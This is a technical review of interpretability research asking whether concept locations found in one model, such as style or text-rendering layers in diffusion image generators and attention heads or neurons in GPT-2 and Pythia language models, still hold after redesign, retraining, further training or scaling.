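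Editing the weights is a harder test, since the change has to work without anyone supplying a second prompt. The group's editing method, LocoEdit, rewrites the key and value matrices of the located layers. Let W₀ be an old key matrix, X the text embeddings of the last token of the concept's name, and X′ the corresponding embeddings from prompts without the concept. The new matrix W minimizes

‖XW − X′W₀‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

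The first term makes the concept's name produce the keys that the neutral prompt produced under the old weights. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones. The problem has an exact solution, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(XᵀX′W₀ + λW₀), so no further training is needed. The value matrices change the same way.

LocoEdit removed styles, altered trademarked characters such as Snoopy, and updated facts in all four Stable Diffusion models, including OpenJourney. It weakened style more in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney than in 2.1 and SD-XL. The style edits barely affected unrelated prompts, whose average CLIP score fell from 30.04 to 29.99.

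LocoGen found layers in DeepFloyd where a different prompt changed the picture, but editing the weights of those layers produced meaningless images. The researchers attribute this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. In CLIP, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so "Gogh" is the first token that can carry information about the whole name, and LocoEdit changes how the U-Net processes that token. In T5, every token can draw on every other, so information about Van Gogh can also be in "house" and "style", which an edit to one token doesn't reach. Editing all the tokens might destroy too much of the rest of the prompt.

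The search procedure transferred to DeepFloyd and returned locations, but the edit did not transfer. One hypothesis is that the edit also relied on a property of CLIP. If so, an editing method can depend heavily on a part of the model that it doesn't change.

### When the prompt leaves the choice open

LocoGen finds where a new prompt can override the old one. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, argue that this may not be where the model fills in details that the prompt leaves unspecified. For example, "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but the picture usually shows one. They generated many pictures from such prompts, labelled each with a classifier, and trained a linear probe on every attention layer to predict the label.

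In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes worked best near the middle of the U-Net, and better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Steering was also more effective after self-attention layers. Gender bias, measured as the distance between the actual shares of men and women and an even split, was 0.564 in the original model. Steering after the self-attention layers reduced it to 0.085, while steering after the cross-attention layers of the same blocks reduced it only to 0.365. The gender steering used the self-attention layers of the middle block and the first up-block with attention. LocoGen's windows were in the same part of the U-Net, but in the cross-attention layers.

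In SD-XL, findings about cross-attention and self-attention layers can be compared on nearly the same concept. LocoGen could change who appears as US president through five adjacent cross-attention layers. For the prompt "a photo of the USA president", which usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, Zaleska and colleagues selected 20 of the 70 self-attention layers. Steering these towards Obama succeeded in 83% of 100 pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers and 91% for all 70, although steering all 70 damaged the pictures more. That random layers worked about half the time suggests that many self-attention layers influence which president appears. In SD-XL, it is therefore easier to locate the layers through which the prompt sets who appears than the layers that determine this when the prompt leaves it open.

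The result also depends on how finely researchers divide a concept. *Abstract-LoRA* (Hu, 2026) repeated the prompt-swapping test on larger blocks of SD-XL. Replacing "woman" with "man" in one block changed the person but not the background, while replacing "plain background" with "complex background" in another changed the background but not the person. The style block came from B-LoRA, an earlier style-transfer method that had treated subject and background together as "content". *UnZipLoRA* (2024) also found B-LoRA's division between subject and style too coarse, and assigned more blocks to each. A location for "content" in one model may therefore cover several locations that a later study would separate, in which case there is no single location to transfer to the next model.

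### Movement during denoising

None of these locations specifies a denoising step, either. LocoGen, for example, changes the prompt in the same layers at every step. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) examined whether a concept stays in one place throughout denoising. It trained a single sparse autoencoder, with 10,240 features, on four attention blocks of SD-XL over all 50 steps. Earlier work had usually trained a separate autoencoder for each block, which made features hard to match between blocks.

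The study measured how much of each concept's feature activity occurred in each of the four blocks. For most concepts, a block late in the down stage had the largest share throughout denoising, but its share generally fell over the run while those of the middle block and a block in the up stage grew. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, some individual features in the down block were active early and then faded as others in the up block became active.

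The features for a concept also changed within each block. In the down block, the overlap between a concept's top five features and those at the start of the run fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and the other three blocks showed the same trend. These measurements show which features are active, not which ones control the image, and the dictionary covers only four blocks, so they don't prove that LocoGen's windows would move if it were run separately for early and late steps. But they make it likely that "layer 45" is an average over a process in which different layers matter at different times. This would affect transfer even between closely related models, since a successor that makes its picture in a single step has no early and late steps to match.

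Style was again the hardest case. Lei and Yao tried to erase five styles, including Van Gogh's and Monet's, by suppressing the features most associated with each. Increasing the number of features from 10 to 50 per block generally weakened the styles without fully removing them. The styles largely disappeared for the prompts used to find the features, so part of the difficulty was that the features did not generalize to new prompts.

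Lei and Yao's stability tests give a rough baseline for how much disagreement to expect within a single model. When they repeated the search in SD-XL with the same prompts but different starting noise for the pictures, the two top-ten lists had an overlap score of 0.525, or about seven shared features out of ten. The score was 0.811 when they instead used two random halves of the prompts. A researcher who compared two generators using only one set of starting noise could therefore mistake variation from the noise for a difference between the models, which is why Lei and Yao averaged over several sets.

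## Do locations hold when an image generator's U-Net is replaced by a transformer?

A concept's location in a U-Net is often described in terms of the network's shape. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) describes an experiment that switched off each of SD-XL's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn. The two that stood out were "down.2.1", on the shrinking path, and "up.0.1", on the enlarging path. Switching off "down.2.1" changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects, while "up.0.1" seemed to add most of the colours and textures. A diffusion transformer has neither path, so these names don't refer to any of its blocks.

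A layer's relative depth can be measured in a transformer too, but it doesn't indicate spatial resolution as it does in a U-Net. A U-Net's grid is coarsest at the halfway point, where each cell covers a large part of the picture, while each image token in a transformer covers the same small patch halfway through as at the start.

The two designs can also differ in how they handle the prompt. In Stable Diffusion's U-Net, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors from the encoder. Konovalova and colleagues explain that FLUX.1 keeps text and image in separate residual streams for its first 19 blocks ("double-stream") and joins them in the other 38 ("single-stream"). Every block updates the text vectors as well as the image vectors. By block 10, the vectors for "Van Gogh" have therefore been updated many times and may contain information about the picture.

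LocoGen, a search method designed for U-Nets, can't be used in its original form on FLUX.1. It gives a few layers the text encoder's output for a different prompt, but a block in the middle of FLUX.1 takes text vectors that earlier blocks have already processed. For this reason, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, consider the method unsuitable for such models. PixArt-α doesn't have this problem because it kept cross-attention.

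### Measuring how much a word adds to the picture

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, developed a search that works for both kinds of transformer. It relies on the attention contribution, which measures how much a word in the prompt changes a patch of the picture in a given block:

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ ‖

Here i is an image token, j is a text token, and the sum runs over the block's attention heads h. Each head computes the attention weight aₕ(i, j) by comparing the image token's query with the text token's key and then applying a softmax. The vector vₕ(j) is the text token's value in that head, and the matrix Oₕ converts it into the form that the head adds to the image token. The double bars denote the length of the resulting vector.

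If one head adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), the sum is (3, 4) and the contribution is its length, 5. If the second head adds (−3, 0) instead, the two cancel out and the contribution is 0. Attention weights alone would not show this, because both heads still attend to the word.

The researchers generate pictures from prompts that contain a concept, such as "the Batman walking through a desert". For each block, they average the contribution of the concept's tokens over all image tokens, prompts and seeds. They then select the K blocks with the highest averages, whether or not those blocks are adjacent. One set of pictures is enough to score every block, whereas LocoGen needs a new set for each window.

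Zarei and colleagues check the selected blocks by swapping prompts, because a large contribution doesn't prove that a block controls the concept. The chosen blocks receive a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert", and the others keep the original. In PixArt-α, this requires changing only the input to cross-attention. For FLUX, the researchers run the model on both prompts and copy the text stream from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the original run. Each chosen block then gets text vectors that have passed through the blocks before it.

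Their dataset covers six categories, with separate prompts for finding the blocks and for testing them:

| Category | Example | Concepts | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | Van Gogh | 1,108 | 55,400 |
| Copyrighted characters | Batman | 31 | 1,550 |
| Unsafe content | a dead body covered in blood | 50 | 1,500 |
| Celebrities | Albert Einstein | 30 | 1,350 |
| Landmarks | the Eiffel Tower | 20 | 600 |
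| Animals | a black panther | 40 | 2,000 |

The researchers judged the pictures using CLIP scores, a similarity score for style, and a vision-language model's answers about whether the concept was visible.

### Concentrated and diffuse concepts

Zarei and colleagues searched for concept locations in PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, FLUX, which has 57, and SANA, which has 10 by their count. For each concept, they selected 40% of a model's blocks, then counted how often they had selected each block. In SANA, the selections were concentrated in a narrow set of blocks. In PixArt-α they were more spread out, though some blocks were still selected consistently. These counts show how much the selected blocks overlap between concepts, but not how many blocks each concept needs, because the researchers fixed the share of blocks in advance.

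Varying K, the number of blocks in which the prompt is swapped, shows how widely control over a concept is spread. In FLUX, swapping the prompt in a given number of blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than it removed animals, so control over animals is more spread out. For copyrighted characters, swapping it in two of the 57 blocks was enough to lower the CLIP score noticeably, while the other two models required more blocks.

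Information about a concept can be spread more widely through a model than control over it. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) recognized risky concepts in FLUX using one number from each of the 24 attention heads in a block. Combining all 57 blocks gave 99.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the best single block and below 60% for several others. A detector can use all these blocks together, so it doesn't need a single location.

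Even concepts in the same category can differ in how many blocks must be changed to remove them. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. The researchers grouped artists by the number of blocks needed and used GPT-4o, a language model, to check whether the groups matched known traits of their work. Its output linked abstract, simple styles to fewer blocks and detailed, textured ones to more. This is only suggestive, since a language model can often produce a plausible pattern for an arbitrary grouping.

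LocoGen had placed Van Gogh's style in two of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 16 cross-attention layers, compared with 12 of 28 blocks in the transformer. These figures can't show that styles are more spread out in transformers, because the two methods use different criteria. LocoGen chooses the window of layers with the largest effect, even if traces of the style remain. Zarei and colleagues count a style as removed only when the image is comparable to one generated without the style in the prompt.

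### How good are the selected blocks?

Zarei and colleagues compared their selection with a brute-force search on PixArt-α. The search tried all 28 windows of six consecutive blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first, and kept the one that removed style best.

| Six blocks chosen by | Drop in CLIP score | Drop in style score |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |
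| Attention contribution | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |

The faster method achieved about 85% of the effect in roughly a twenty-eighth of the time, even though it could choose from 376,740 sets of six blocks and brute force was limited to 28 sets. Attention contribution is therefore a good guide to which blocks control style, but it doesn't reliably find the best set. It also only ranks the blocks, so researchers still have to swap prompts to find out how many a concept needs.

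Zarei and colleagues also tested whether the selected blocks are useful for removing a concept permanently. To remove Batman from PixArt-α, for example, one can fine-tune it on pictures of a generic character with captions that mention Batman. They did this for the 30 artists whose styles PixArt-α reproduces best, using "a painting" as the neutral replacement. Fine-tuning only five of the 28 blocks erased the styles about as well as fine-tuning all of them. It also did less damage to other styles and to picture quality, ran 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

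Fine-tuning five blocks can be enough, even though swapping the prompt for Van Gogh's style takes about 12. This may be because swapping only withholds the style from the selected blocks, while fine-tuning can train them to counteract what the other blocks add. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the concept is absent from the blocks it left unchanged.

### Written text inside pictures

The best direct comparison between U-Nets and a transformer concerns the words on signs, book covers and similar objects in a picture. Staniszewski and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as 'A sign that says "love"' and 'A sign that says "stop"'. They ran the model on the second prompt and saved the text keys and values of every attention layer. Then they ran it on the first prompt, replaced one layer's keys and values with the saved ones, and used text-recognition software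 to read the sign.

In a U-Net with fixed text vectors, this is equivalent to giving the layer a different prompt, because its text keys and values depend only on the encoder's output. In a transformer with joint attention, the saved values also include the changes made by earlier blocks. The same procedure therefore works for both designs. It produced these locations:

| Model | Design | Attention layers tested | Located layers | Relative depth |
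|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | U-Net | 70 | 55, 56, 57 | 0.79–0.81 |
| DeepFloyd IF | U-Net | 22 | 17 | 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Transformer | 24 | 10 | 0.42 |

In each model, the located layers contain less than 1% of the parameters. The layer numbers differ across all the models, but the relative depth is similar in the two U-Nets. Applying that relative depth to Stable Diffusion 3, which is a transformer, would predict a location around layer 19, nine layers too late. The comparison includes only one transformer, so it is unclear whether the earlier location is typical of transformers.

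The layers also differ in how much they control. In SD-XL, patching the three located layers gave a text-accuracy score of 0.32, almost the same as patching all 70 (0.34). Patching layer 55 alone had nearly no effect. In Stable Diffusion 3, patching layer 10 gave 0.68 on simple prompts. An adapted version of prompt-to-prompt, an editing method that isn't limited to located layers, reached 0.90 but changed the rest of the picture more. The paper concludes that a single layer is responsible for written text in Stable Diffusion 3, but these scores suggest that other layers contribute too.

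Another test checked whether the located layers control anything besides written text. The researchers patched in a prompt with a different word and a different scene, such as a book cover in place of a sign. In all three models, the written word tended to follow the new prompt, while the scene stayed close to the original. The effect on the word was weakest in Stable Diffusion 3, where the output matched the new word only slightly better than the old one (0.304 against 0.276). The test didn't cover artistic style. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen located Monet's style in layers 16 to 18, which include the layer that controls written text if both papers number the layers the same way.

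Locating a concept in other designs may take more than the layer number used for a U-Net or a diffusion transformer. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) studies generators that build a picture scale by scale, from coarse to fine, and traces each concept by layer, scale and position.

### FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5

Four procedures that researchers applied to both the FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 families found different blocks in each, although locations should transfer more easily between two transformers than from a U-Net to a transformer. Both families have a plain sequence of blocks and use joint attention.

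*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) replaced LocoEdit's search with a test that set the key and value projections to zero in three neighbouring attention layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score dropped over 100 ordinary captions. *Seg4Diff* (2025) looked for the layers whose attention best outlines the objects in a picture. *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) looked for blocks whose average image activation is nearly the same whatever the starting noise. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) broke down the MLPs of 16 blocks into sparse features and traced which earlier features feed into a later one.

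| Procedure | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the match with the caption (*Concept Removal*) | 18–20 | 1–3 |
| Best outlines of objects (*Seg4Diff*) | 9 | 12 and 17 |
| Same average activation for different starting noise (Kwon and colleagues) | 0 and 5–15 | 19–40 |
| Main image-stream sources for features in block 12 (Mazur and colleagues) | 4–9 | 0–1 and 4–7 |

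Each row compares the two families using one procedure, but different rows measure different things. *DiFuse* (2026) reports that another procedure, which skips one block at a time, selected ten blocks in FLUX.1, scattered from block 0 to block 56.

The prompts used for the search probably don't explain the third row. When Kwon and colleagues repeated their search in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with prompts from a different dataset, the two lists of blocks had an average overlap score of 0.98. The fourth row is less certain because it comes from only five target features per model, which the researchers had to select anew in each model's dictionary. Block 12 is also halfway through the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has 24 blocks, but only a fifth of the way through FLUX.1. It is almost two thirds of the way through if one counts only FLUX.1's double-stream blocks, so relative depth depends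 on which blocks one counts.

Kwon and colleagues also examined individual blocks by weakening a block's average image activation during the first part of denoising while keeping the differences between patches. This made the pictures more varied, in ways that depended on the block. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, blocks 1 to 3 mostly changed colour, block 0 often changed the subject's size, and block 14 tended to make textures coarser. FLUX.1 also had blocks with characteristic effects, but they didn't correspond one-to-one with those in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

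Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *TexTailor*. They ran 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations on Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen Image, another transformer with joint attention. They altered one block at a time, by removing it, blanking its text input or doubling the strength of that input. Within each model, a block that was important for colour tended to be important for shape and position too.

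The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compared attributes within a model, while Kwon and colleagues compared models. They also measured different effects. Li and colleagues tested whether the picture matched the prompt, and a block that carries much of the prompt's information will affect every attribute the prompt mentions. Kwon and colleagues kept the text input fixed and looked at features that the prompt mostly didn't specify.

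To make pictures match their prompts better, Li and colleagues strengthened the text in blocks 3, 9, 15 and 21 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and in blocks 3, 9, 15, 21 and 27 of Qwen Image. They chose evenly spaced blocks from a broad region where strengthening the text helped, so the matching numbers don't show that an exact location transferred. The exact choice of blocks made only a moderate difference to some attributes. In FLUX.1, strengthening the text in five random blocks improved colour 63% as much as using the selected blocks did, and shape 29% as much.

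### Versions of one model, and the order of content and style

Locations agree better between versions of the same model. *Seg4Diff* selected layer 9 in both Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5. Mazur and colleagues compared two versions of FLUX.1 that have the same architecture but generate a picture in different numbers of steps, four and 50. For features in block 12 near the end of denoising, 88% of the image-stream connections in the four-step version came from blocks 0–1 and 4–7, compared with 80% in the 50-step version. Block 3 was nearly inactive in both. Block 2 was nearly inactive in the four-step version but supplied 6% of the connections in the 50-step version.

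A new version of a model can also change the number of blocks. The two FLUX.2 models examined in *Flat Features, Detailed Images?* (2026) have eight double-stream blocks followed by 24 single-stream blocks, so they have no block 40 to which a finding about block 40 of FLUX.1 could apply. Both FLUX.2 models responded more strongly to instructions for extra detail in their single-stream blocks. However, the pattern varied so much across the models in the study that the method gives every block the same weight.

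The order in which a model handles content and style may transfer more widely than block numbers do. *SplitFlux* (2025) gave different ranges of FLUX.1's blocks a second prompt and checked which parts of it appeared in the picture:

| Blocks with the second prompt | New content appears | New style appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

In SD-XL, LocoGen also located objects earlier than style, and B-LoRA's content block comes before its style block, as Hu notes. Someone searching a new generator for a style could reasonably start in its later blocks. That range is wide, though, since blocks 30 to 57 are almost half of FLUX.1. Despite the result in the first row, blocks 1 to 19 may still use the prompt. Li and colleagues found that blanking the text in early blocks did more damage than blanking it in late ones. Perhaps the original prompt in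 later blocks can override a different prompt in the early ones but cannot make up for missing text.

### What changed along with the design

The comparison between SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 can't show that the transformer changed where written text is located, because the two models also differ in training data, text encoders and training method. Comparisons among Zarei and colleagues' three transformers have the same problem. SANA uses a small language model as its text encoder and PixArt-α uses T5, so SANA's more concentrated selections could be due to the encoder, the number of blocks or the data. No study has trained a U-Net and a transformer on the same pictures with the same text encoder and then searched both for the same concepts.

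There is some evidence that different text encoders can give different results within the same image network. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained probes on the text tokens for an object to detect whether the object was present in the picture. In FLUX.1, whose text tokens come from T5, the probes were most accurate at intermediate denoising steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has text tokens from both T5 and CLIP. Probes on its T5 tokens behaved much as they did in FLUX.1, with similar patterns across attention heads, while probes on its CLIP tokens had low accuracy at every step.

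Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, came closest to changing one thing at a time. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to draw two objects in a specified arrangement, and varied the text encoder. All the models learned the task almost perfectly. When the words were represented by random vectors, the transformer used two cross-attention heads, one to read the spatial relation and the other to read the properties of each object. With T5, which had already combined this information, the transformer read both from a single text token. The task is far simpler than ordinary image generation, but the result shows that changing the text encoder can change which parts of a transformer do a job, even when the transformer's design and task stay the same.

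## Do the same parts of a language model do the same job after retraining, longer training or scaling?

In the image generators, a new design usually came with new training data, a new text encoder and a new seed. With language models, researchers can change the seed, the amount of training or the size while keeping almost everything else the same. They can retrain small models many times with different seeds. The research group EleutherAI has also published Pythia, a family of open models that all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. It includes many sizes, with 154 checkpoints for each.

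### Retraining from another seed

Bali and colleagues trained 26 configurations of a GPT-style language model from scratch. Twenty-four were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 attention heads per layer, with or without MLPs, each trained with one of two algorithms. The researchers trained each small configuration 50 times from different seeds. The other two configurations were versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 124 million parameters, each trained five times.

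They then looked for each head of one copy in the other copies, using their score for matching attention patterns. For a head h in the first copy and another copy n, the score is

s(h, n) = maxₖ meanₚ cos(Aₕ(p), Aₖ(p))

Here Aₕ(p) is the table of attention weights that head h produces on prompt p, the mean is over 100 prompts, and k runs over the heads in the same layer of copy n. The score s(h, n) is h's average similarity to its best match in that layer. The head's stability is the average of these scores over all the other copies. For example, if the scores for three other copies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the head's stability is 0.7.

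In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer was at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8 in the 8- and 12-layer models. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with the number of layers.

Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated patterns usually have a cosine above zero, and a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads have a counterpart. Some of the dip in the middle layers probably reflects lower redundancy there. Heads in the same early or late layer resemble one another, so a head in layer 1 may have several good matches. Heads in the middle layers are more distinctive, so a head in layer 5 matches well only if the other model has its particular counterpart.

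Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because of how it is measured. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's attention is identical in every head, and attention patterns can't differ much between heads on a short prompt.

When the researchers allowed matches from any layer, the best match for most heads was still in the same layer, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. So after these models are retrained, a head's old layer number is a reasonable first guess for where to find its match, but its old head number is useless.

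Half of the configurations used Adam and half used AdamW, a variant with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Heads were clearly more stable with AdamW in the deeper models and in all the models without MLPs, although the models predicted text about equally well with either algorithm. Weight size may be the reason. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Two laboratories using the same design and data could therefore get different amounts of agreement between their models because of a setting that hardly affects performance.

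Bali and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones. The correlations were small and noisy, but they give no reason to treat the heads that are hard to match as unimportant.

The residual stream varied less across retrained copies than the attention heads did. The researchers measured its similarity with CKA, which uses a different scale from the head-matching score, so the size of the difference means little. The result suggests that retrained copies carry similar information at each layer, even if different heads put it there. CKA ignores rotations, so the result does not show that a steering vector from one copy would work in another.

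### Neurons and previous-token heads

Individual neurons rarely have a close counterpart in a retrained model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded every MLP neuron in five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens of text. They scored neuron i of one model by its excess correlation:

excess(i) = meanₘ [maxⱼ ρ(i, j) − maxⱼ ρ′(i, j)]

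Here m runs over the other four models, and ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of model m. The second term, ρ′, is the same correlation after a random rotation has mixed the neurons in each layer of model m. We need to subtract it because the best of many thousands of candidate neurons will correlate somewhat with neuron i by chance.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary. The neurons above it usually had a clear meaning. Some were active on one letter of the alphabet, one when the previous token contained a comma, and another on medical text. A neuron's closest counterpart tended to be at a similar depth.

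Longer training only slightly raises the share of neurons that meet the same threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that fewer than 5% met it after 100,000 training steps and nearly 6% after 300,000. Most neurons that met it early kept meeting it, especially in later layers.

Despite these figures, the remaining neurons may still carry the same information in each model. Two models can represent the same property with different combinations of neurons, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues saw in image classifiers. But an important neuron in one model will usually have no single counterpart in the retrained model.

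Trott chose a much easier target: heads that attend from each token to the one before it. Such heads are useful to almost any language model. The study covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each in nine versions with different seeds, and gave them sentences from ten English stories. Each head's score was

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σᵢ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the previous token, and the sum starts at the second token. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

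The highest-scoring heads developed at nearly the same point in training in all the models. Their scores rose steeply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the number of training steps explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. In the larger models, the scores started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher peaks.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across the four sizes, the heads tended somewhat towards the middle layers, but the agreement was low overall. A one-layer difference between seeds would not much hinder someone repeating the search, but a tool that reads a fixed layer and head would fail. Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not test whether they contributed to the model's predictions.

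### Other heads take over during longer training

Continuing a training run changes a model less than retraining it from scratch, because the model starts from its existing weights and coordinates. A head's number refers to the same head at each checkpoint, but the head that does a job at one checkpoint may not do it at a later one.

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues traced circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

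| Task | Example prompt | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Continue with "Mary" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | Prefer "he" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Continue with a number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Prefer "are" to "is" |

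At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much the model's performance would change if they corrupted each connection between attention heads and MLPs. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the performance when all other connections carried activations from a misleading prompt. For the first task, that prompt has Mary giving the drink, so the right answer becomes "John".

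The circuit for the indirect-object task works in three steps:

1. Induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) use this information to direct later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

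In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped acting as one after 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The model continued to perform the task. The main successor head, which raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", also changed. It was head 9 of layer 5 for much of training, but towards the end that head lost its successor behaviour just as head 0 of layer 11 began to show more of it.

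Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step of the indirect-object circuit, they disrupted the heads of the expected type and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disrupting everything that could influence that step. A ratio of 100% would mean that the expected heads account for the whole step. Once the circuit had formed, the ratios stayed fairly steady, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads.

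The researchers selected the heads afresh at each checkpoint by testing what each head did and whether removing it hurt performance. The steady ratios therefore support a claim about types of head rather than individual heads. For example, head 6 of layer 4 was a name-mover, a head that copies the name, at 10 billion tokens but not at 50 billion. Its location didn't transfer to the later checkpoint, but the localization procedure did, since the same tests could also identify the name-mover that replaced it.

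More recent studies have found similar turnover in larger models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked how several Pythia models handle subject-verb agreement over training. In the model with a billion parameters, two heads in layer 15 accounted for almost all of this behavior early on. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed so until training ended at step 143,000. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end, and the leading heads often changed after performance had settled.

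Induction heads, which continue repeated text, also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tested every head at ten checkpoints in Pythia 1B and in two models from another open family, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. All three models could continue repeated text early in training. But the heads responsible when the ability first appeared had an overlap score of about a third with those responsible at the end, which is the score two lists of ten heads get if they share five. Induction heads are among the best candidates for a universal mechanism, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping to reuse a list of heads.

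Relying on an outdated location can make a model worse. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tracked three heads in layer 7 on one task. Head 4 helped early in training, head 5 was prominent at step 3,000, and head 2 still helped at the end. By step 32,000, removing head 4 or head 5 improved the model's performance on the task, so a developer who strengthened head 4 because of the early finding would have made the later model worse. In the same study, recovering 80% of the performance took 24 components at step 1,000 but only 13 at step 143,000.

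Some heads keep their roles longer than others. In the study of induction heads, there was no such turnover among heads that attend mainly to the start of the text, a pattern called an attention sink. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracked a model's components and knowledge during training, as the number of active heads grew from 113 to 423, about 41% of the total. It found that heads with general roles were more stable than heads specialized for particular answers, which often became inactive again or took on more general roles. Someone looking for a particular concept is more likely to be interested in the less stable, specialized heads.

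Most of these comparisons of heads test what happens when a head's output is changed, but Bali and colleagues' matching score and Trott's study use only attention patterns. A head's attention pattern and its effect on the output can develop separately. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found a group of heads in OLMo that already affected the output at step 1,000, before their characteristic attention pattern had formed. In Pythia at step 512, another group had the pattern but not the effect. The types of attention pattern still appeared in the same order in all three designs studied, with previous-token heads among the first. Trott's timing result may therefore hold for the patterns without showing exactly when the heads became useful.

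The results also depend on whether researchers look at whole heads or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each input and measured how much of it recurred across inputs for the same task in the same model. For circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, median reuse was 88.6% with one tracing method and 78.4% with another. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%. A list of neurons that changes this much between prompts is unlikely to stay the same after further training. Reuse across inputs also peaked early in training and then declined.

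### Larger versions of a model

Models of different sizes learned the four tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied after similar amounts of text. In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster, and the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, learned the indirect-object task more slowly than the mid-sized ones. The shared training data may explain much of this agreement. If every model is trained on the same kinds of sentence equally often, the timing could depend as much on the text as on the models.

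The indirect-object algorithm was also similar in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest did the task without duplicate-token heads. Larger models tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The components also changed less abruptly during training in the larger models, which is encouraging because most models in use are even larger.

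The same type of attention head can have opposite effects in different models. In the original study of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the probability of the wrong name. Removing these heads from Pythia because of the GPT-2 result would therefore make it worse at the task.

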